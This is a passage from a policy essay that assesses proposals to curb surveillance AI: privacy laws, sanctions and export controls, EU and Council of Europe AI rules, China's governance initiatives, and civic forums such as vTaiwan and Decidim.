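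Wang's proposals on facial recognition have made the least progress. In 2021 she wanted Washington to consider banning police use of the technology, and in her 2023 essay she called for a ban outright. Congress has passed neither a ban nor a general law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. San Francisco and several other cities have restricted their own police's use of facial recognition. Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting biometric data since 2008, but its law exempts state and local government agencies. Trump has also rolled back a Biden-era executive order that was meant to protect civil rights from new surveillance technologies.

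### What privacy laws leave to the police

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, shows that "evil versus evil" is too sweeping a description of the choice outside China. It requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, gives people rights to see and delete their data, and lets independent regulators fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. It binds most public bodies as well as companies. But it doesn't cover police investigations, which fall under a separate and more permissive directive, and national security lies outside EU law, so a European country can still give its intelligence agencies wide powers while holding companies to strict rules.

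China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, shows how wide that gap can be. Beijing modelled it on the European regulation, and companies that break it face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a year's turnover. The 2023 essay is nearly right that the law regulates companies but not the police. Article 33 extends the law to state bodies, and Article 34 requires them to stay within their legal powers and collect no more data than their duties require. But they don't need people's consent when performing official duties, and Article 35 lets them collect data without telling people if notice would impede those duties. Article 26 permits cameras and identification equipment in public places for public security. If an agency breaks the rules, a higher agency or the regulator can order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible.

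These limits do little to restrain Chinese police, who already have very broad powers and against whom no independent court can enforce the rules. Police Cloud could go on combining medical and parcel records while the companies that supplied those records obeyed the privacy law. The United States faces the same risk on a smaller scale. A federal law that regulated only companies' advertising would carry out part of Wang's programme without affecting Section 702 or police cameras.

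### Same tools, different checks

One objection to "evil versus evil" is that it creates a false equivalence. Chinese authorities detained about a million people in camps and prisons in Xinjiang, with the help of lists from the IJOP. Nothing the United States has done under Section 702 compares with that. The comparison is also useful to Beijing. When the Associated Press asked the Xinjiang government about its surveillance, it replied that Western countries use such technology too and called the United States "a true surveillance state".

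Wang and her co-authors answer in the 2023 essay that the two countries differ more in their courts, press and oversight than in their tools. The recent history of Section 702 supports this. The surveillance court refused one certification in 2025 before approving others, ODNI publishes the number of targets every year, and Congress let the law lapse while newspapers argued about it. By contrast, a former government engineer told Kang that officials in Xinjiang heard that the IJOP's lists were "absolutely correct".

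The American checks also have weaknesses. The surveillance court works largely in secret, and the order that now keeps collection going was still unpublished in late June. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the board that had reviewed Section 702. The 2023 essay calls the American press "(currently) free" and warns of a vicious cycle in which surveillance weakens the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. It cites the FBI's harassment of Martin Luther King Jr. and the New York police's profiling of Muslims. This also explains why the essay supports banning police facial recognition even though it locates the danger in weak oversight, since a ban protects people even if the overseers later fail.

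Their answer is sound, but it gives up much of the original slogan. If courts and a free press make such a difference, an American system under real oversight is a better alternative than Wang acknowledged in 2021, even before any reform.

### Would a better example change what others buy?

Wang wants the United States to start "leading by example". That would work only if other governments noticed that American law had improved and chose differently as a result. She gives no example of this happening.

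The buyers who worry her most seem the least likely to respond to an American example. Autocracies and weak democracies buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and a government trying to control protesters has little reason to prefer a supplier with better privacy standards. Strong democracies might care more, but they already buy relatively little of their surveillance AI from Chinese companies, so an American example could change less there. A good privacy law also doesn't necessarily restrain a country's own exporters. Germany has the European regulation, but the German company Utimaco still supplied technology for Pakistan's phone-tapping system.

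Governments copy one another's laws, sometimes selectively. China borrowed Europe's privacy rules for companies but placed almost no new limits on its police. Other governments might copy an American privacy law in the same way. Such a law would also come years after Europe set an example.

Changes in American law have influenced foreign decisions when foreigners' own data was involved. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that allowed companies to send Europeans' data to the United States, partly because of Section 702. President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that added privacy safeguards and let people in qualifying countries seek review of complaints about American surveillance. The European Commission approved a new agreement in 2023. But Europe was enforcing its own law, with a great deal of American business at stake, rather than following an example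 or choosing between American and Chinese suppliers.

This suggests that reforms would have the most influence abroad if they protected people abroad. Wang ends her article by asking Washington to uphold its standards "for everyone who uses U.S. technology, domestically and around the world". The warrant rule at the centre of the 2026 debate would protect Americans, but a Kenyan with an American email account could still be targeted without an individual warrant.

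## Sanctions, standards and binding rules across borders

Wang argues in her fourth premise that, to contain techno-authoritarianism, Washington should also work with like-minded governments on binding rules for technology companies and consider sanctions on those that help China's mass surveillance. Governments have since tried much of what she proposed, but their rules often do not cover the police and intelligence agencies that worry her most.

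### Principles and binding rules

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. Wang called them "hazy" in the 2021 article that Human Rights Watch republished, citing "autonomy," "diversity" and "fairness" as examples. A company can describe almost any product as fair, and because the principles are voluntary, nobody can sue it for ignoring them. Wang wanted legal duties instead, such as mandatory human rights due diligence.

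Voluntary principles can still influence law. The OECD recommendation that contains them also defines an AI system, roughly as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Lineage Entries* (Custis, Walker and colleagues) traces this definition into the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and Colorado's AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, used the OECD's 2023 version of the definition in its AI convention. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) cites harmonising terms across countries as one reason.

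A shared definition makes laws easier to reconcile, but it only settles which systems a law covers. It doesn't prohibit any use of those systems, so its success is a weak answer to Wang's argument.

The convention is a better test because it also turns principles into obligations. Article 7 (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each country to "adopt or maintain measures" to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Autonomy is one of the words Wang found hazy, and the drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that countries could apply them flexibly. A country can meet many of the obligations with laws it already has. A treaty can therefore be binding and still vague, although Wang treats vagueness and voluntariness as one problem.

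### The landmine model

Wang and Kenneth Roth proposed a different approach in their 2019 essay for The New York Review of Books. They wanted strong standards adopted by enough governments to shame those that stayed out. They preferred this to a treaty that every country would sign, because getting China to sign would mean weakening the text. As precedents, they cited the 1997 landmine treaty and the treaties on cluster munitions and child soldiers.

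Their standards would have four parts:

- limits on gathering and sharing personal data on a scale that would let someone profile an entire population
- rules on how states acquire and use DNA, facial images and voice samples
- meaningful export controls on surveillance technology
- transparency and public audits for machine-learning tools that governments use in ways that can affect basic rights.

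They conceded that such standards would often not be legally enforceable. Two years later Wang was asking for rules that are.

The analogy partly holds, since a group of willing countries can start without China, and Beijing cares about its reputation. Wang and Roth point out that it arranged tours of the Xinjiang camps for diplomats and journalists after foreign criticism grew. Companies also care about their reputations. In February 2019 the American company Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling human identification technology to the Xinjiang police, but contracts that The New York Times examined in 2021 showed that the police were still getting its equipment through other sellers.

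But a government can give up landmines entirely because they do only one thing, whereas a camera network can help find a missing child as well as a dissident. A campaign would therefore have to stigmatise particular uses of surveillance. Those uses are harder to detect than mines, which leave craters and casualties. Wang's team had to take apart a police app to learn what the IJOP flagged as suspicious. The best targets are practices that have little lawful purpose and that outsiders can detect, such as using software to pick out Uyghurs by their faces.

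Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. That is a bad sign for a norm against surveillance, because governments usually justify surveillance by pointing to threats.

### Sanctions and export controls

The Global Magnitsky Act, which Wang suggested using against companies, lets the US government freeze the American assets of foreigners involved in serious human rights abuses and bar Americans from dealing with them. In July 2020 the Treasury used it against Xinjiang's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, the region's police and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation with its own towns and prisons.

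Export controls restrict goods instead of money. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and in 2019 it added several Chinese surveillance companies, including the camera maker Hikvision. Since 2022 Washington has also required licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and has refused them by default for China. Restricted chips still reach China through smuggling and resale in third countries, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks.

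The 2022 essay that Human Rights Watch republished called for research into whether American restrictions on Chinese technology companies had the intended effect. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a C4ADS report, provides the most relevant evidence since then. It uses government and corporate records to map surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaux are the main buyers and are acquiring AI tools that identify people by body or face. They buy largely through Chinese distributors, above all the three biggest telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview, both under US sanctions, remain major manufacturers of the equipment.

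The Entity List is meant to make American parts harder for Hikvision to get, not to stop Chinese police from buying its cameras, so continued police purchases do not quite prove that the sanctions failed. Procurement records also cannot show how much more the company would have sold without the listing. But Hikvision kept getting American parts for years. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes such cameras four years after the listing. Kondi also finds that China's domestic industry increasingly limits what controls on foreign manufacturers can achieve, and wants governments to target distributors and end users as well.

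Many parts useful for surveillance were never tightly controlled. Police bodies in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 American hard drives in early to mid-2022, according to Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*. Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows* reports that US rules allowed sales of routers, servers and general analytics software to Chinese police. The chip rules have a similar gap. C4ADS (2026), in a report on Xinjiang's data centres, describes a 2024 contract for a vocational school run by the sanctioned paramilitary corps. The contract specifies American processors and graphics cards for a system that tracks students' movements, meals and curfew compliance. These chips are powerful enough to recognise a student in a canteen but too weak to fall under the AI controls, which target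 far more powerful hardware.

The same report shows how little some sanctions restrict. China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the paramilitary corps, although its parent is on a Treasury sanctions list. The listing forbids Americans to invest in the parent, which was never likely to drive away the subsidiary's Chinese customers. C4ADS proposes adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List, and requiring checks after delivery on where sensitive exports end up. Such checks would be difficult in Xinjiang, where the buyer controls access to the building.

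A restriction can change a seller's conduct abroad but leave the buyer free to find another supplier, as when Geedge replaced Sandvine in Pakistan. The existing evidence therefore supports a modest case for sanctions, which can raise costs and keep some companies out of abuses. It does not show that sanctions have reduced surveillance in China or in the countries that buy from it.

### Due diligence after the EU's cuts

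In 2024 the European Union passed the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, the most ambitious law on human rights due diligence. It requires companies to identify and prevent harm to people and the environment in their own operations and those of their business partners, and it lets national authorities penalise companies that don't.

The EU then narrowed the directive before any company had to comply. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. An amending law, Omnibus I, in force since 18 March 2026, raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Foreign companies are covered if they have €1.5 billion of turnover inside the EU, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. National governments have until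 July 2028 to write the directive into their own law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and companies have until July 2029 to comply.

*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that large companies and those linked to American interests were over-represented in the consultations behind Europe's cuts to its due diligence rules. Meeting records can't prove that the lobbying caused the cuts. But Wang hoped that Washington would push its allies towards mandatory due diligence, and American business interests had unusually good access while Europe was weakening it.

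Even the original directive would have suited Wang's purpose badly. It covers a product's suppliers, distribution, transport and storage, but not what the customer does with it. Camera companies, like clothing companies, have to worry about harm in the factories that make their products, but the worst harm from cameras usually comes later, when the police use them. Specialist surveillance companies can also be too small to be covered. Utimaco, the German supplier to Pakistan's phone-tapping system, probably falls below both the old threshold and the new one.

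The EU's export rules come closer to what Wang wants. Since 2021, European companies have had to tell their government if their own checks show that surveillance equipment they plan to export is intended for repression. The government then decides whether to require a licence. The rule covers small companies and takes the customer into account. But it also gives companies a reason not to check carefully, because the duty depends on what they know.

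### Technical standards

Wang wants democracies to work together in technical bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. She describes the ITU as the body that sets 5G standards, but it sets only the overall requirements, while an industry partnership called 3GPP writes the detailed specifications.

ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, but a government with few engineers of its own may simply adopt them. In 2019, Chinese companies, including the camera maker Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU. A good standard could require strong encryption or limit how much a device records, but it could not determine whom the police may watch. Wang and her co-authors recognised this limit in their 2022 essay. Neither that essay nor the 2021 article names a standard that she would change.

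### State use and the national security exemption

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to a binding limit on how police use surveillance AI. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in listed serious offences. To use an exception, police need a national law permitting it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, that approval can come up to 24 hours late. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. These bans have applied since February 2025.

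Police can still use facial recognition on recorded footage, and may do so only hours after someone walks past a camera on the way to a protest. The Act classes this use as high-risk, so it comes with duties such as human oversight, record-keeping and authorisation for searches. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for biometric systems as 2 December 2027.

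The Act regulates what companies sell and what authorities use inside the EU. It doesn't stop a European company from selling a system abroad that European police could not use at home. It also excludes AI used only for national security, which EU law leaves to each member state, according to the proposal text on EU Monitor. If both the police and an intelligence agency used a system, the Act would still cover the police use.

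The Council of Europe's convention, which countries outside Europe can also join, has a similar exemption. Its preamble opposes using AI for repression through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but Article 3 does not require countries to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence entirely. For private companies, countries can either apply the convention's obligations or choose "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary.

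ECNL (2023), a European group that works on civil society law, argued against a blanket national security exemption while governments were still negotiating the AI convention. The European Convention on Human Rights already lets governments restrict some rights for national security if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. ECNL saw no reason for a looser rule on AI, especially since countries that never joined the human rights convention could join the AI convention. Its lawyer Francesca Fanucci later told SecurityWeek that the final text was so "fraught with caveats" that it might be hard to enforce.

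The drafters required exempt activities to respect international human rights law, and they kept ordinary police work within the convention as long as national security is not at stake. These limits would matter in a country whose courts can question a claim of national security. Elsewhere, a government could use the exemption much more widely. Beijing, for example, presents its campaign in Xinjiang as a fight against separatism, terrorism and extremism, so it could invoke the exemption for nearly everything the IJOP does. It would still have duties under other human rights treaties, but nobody in Xinjiang can enforce those now.

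The convention isn't in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified.

### China's proposals

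Beijing offers its own rules for AI. Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for Belt and Road countries in October 2023, and a 13-point action plan followed in 2025. Both emphasise national sovereignty. The action plan would put the United Nations at the centre of digital governance and supports developing countries in pursuing AI "in line with their national conditions". Yaqiu Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the plan mentions personal privacy and data security but not freedom of expression or access to information. She is not Maya Wang, but shares many of her concerns.

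These proposals extend internet sovereignty to AI. They require little of a government that wants to watch its own citizens. They also offer poorer countries a share of a technology that those countries fear American companies will monopolise, a concern that a treaty about rights does not address.

Yaqiu Wang sees hypocrisy in Beijing's talk of inclusive governance, and notes that China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024. This example is unfair, because the convention was open only to members, the EU and the outside countries that had helped to negotiate it, and China was not one of them. A better example is China's refusal that same month to endorse a blueprint for the ethical use of military AI, which dozens of countries backed at a summit in Seoul. Her third example is a summit in Spain in early 2026, where both China and the United States did not join a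 joint declaration on military AI.

Maya Wang's evidence about China's domestic rules is stronger. Since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that "incites subversion of state power". These rules are binding on technology companies and can have effects abroad. The China Media Project, a research group, tested a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from Alibaba and found that it repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. One chatbot is weak evidence, but it fits her second premise better than cameras do, because a language model can express a political position in its answers.

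### An uncensored internet and public forums

Maya Wang also wants democracies to build an alternative to the Digital Silk Road, and her most ambitious idea is an internet free from censorship and surveillance. There is money for foreign networks: the EU's Global Gateway programme, launched in 2021, set out to raise up to €300 billion for infrastructure by 2027, including digital projects. But the recipient country's government usually controls its internet providers, and can order them to install a Geedge gateway even on a network that Europeans financed.

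The United States has shifted its offer towards AI, announcing plans in February 2026 to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models and help people adopt them. That could give buyers another choice, though not necessarily one that meets Wang's human rights standards. American models will also have to compete on price. Chinese models are popular in developing countries partly because they cost little to run, and local developers can adapt many of them freely.

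Wang's other proposal is to build digital public forums, where people can discuss public questions without a company profiting from their attention. She gives Taiwan and Barcelona as models. In Taiwan, members of the civic hacker collective g0v helped create vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on new laws. vTaiwan has used Polis, software that shows people short statements and asks whether they agree. Users cannot reply to one another, which leaves less room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups. Participants in a 2015 consultation on Uber agreed enough on matters such as insurance and licensing to influence the rules Taiwan adopted the next year.

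Barcelona launched its platform, Decidim, in 2016 and used it to gather and debate proposals for the city's four-year plan. The software is free, and other cities and organisations have since adopted it.

These results are real but small compared with the problem Wang describes, and her essays do not report them. Officials in both places could decide how much of the public's advice to take. Both places also had competitive elections before they had the software, so their experience is not evidence that a forum would make a less democratic government more accountable. A forum also does not do the job of a safe city system, so a mayor worried about crime could install Decidim and still buy the cameras.
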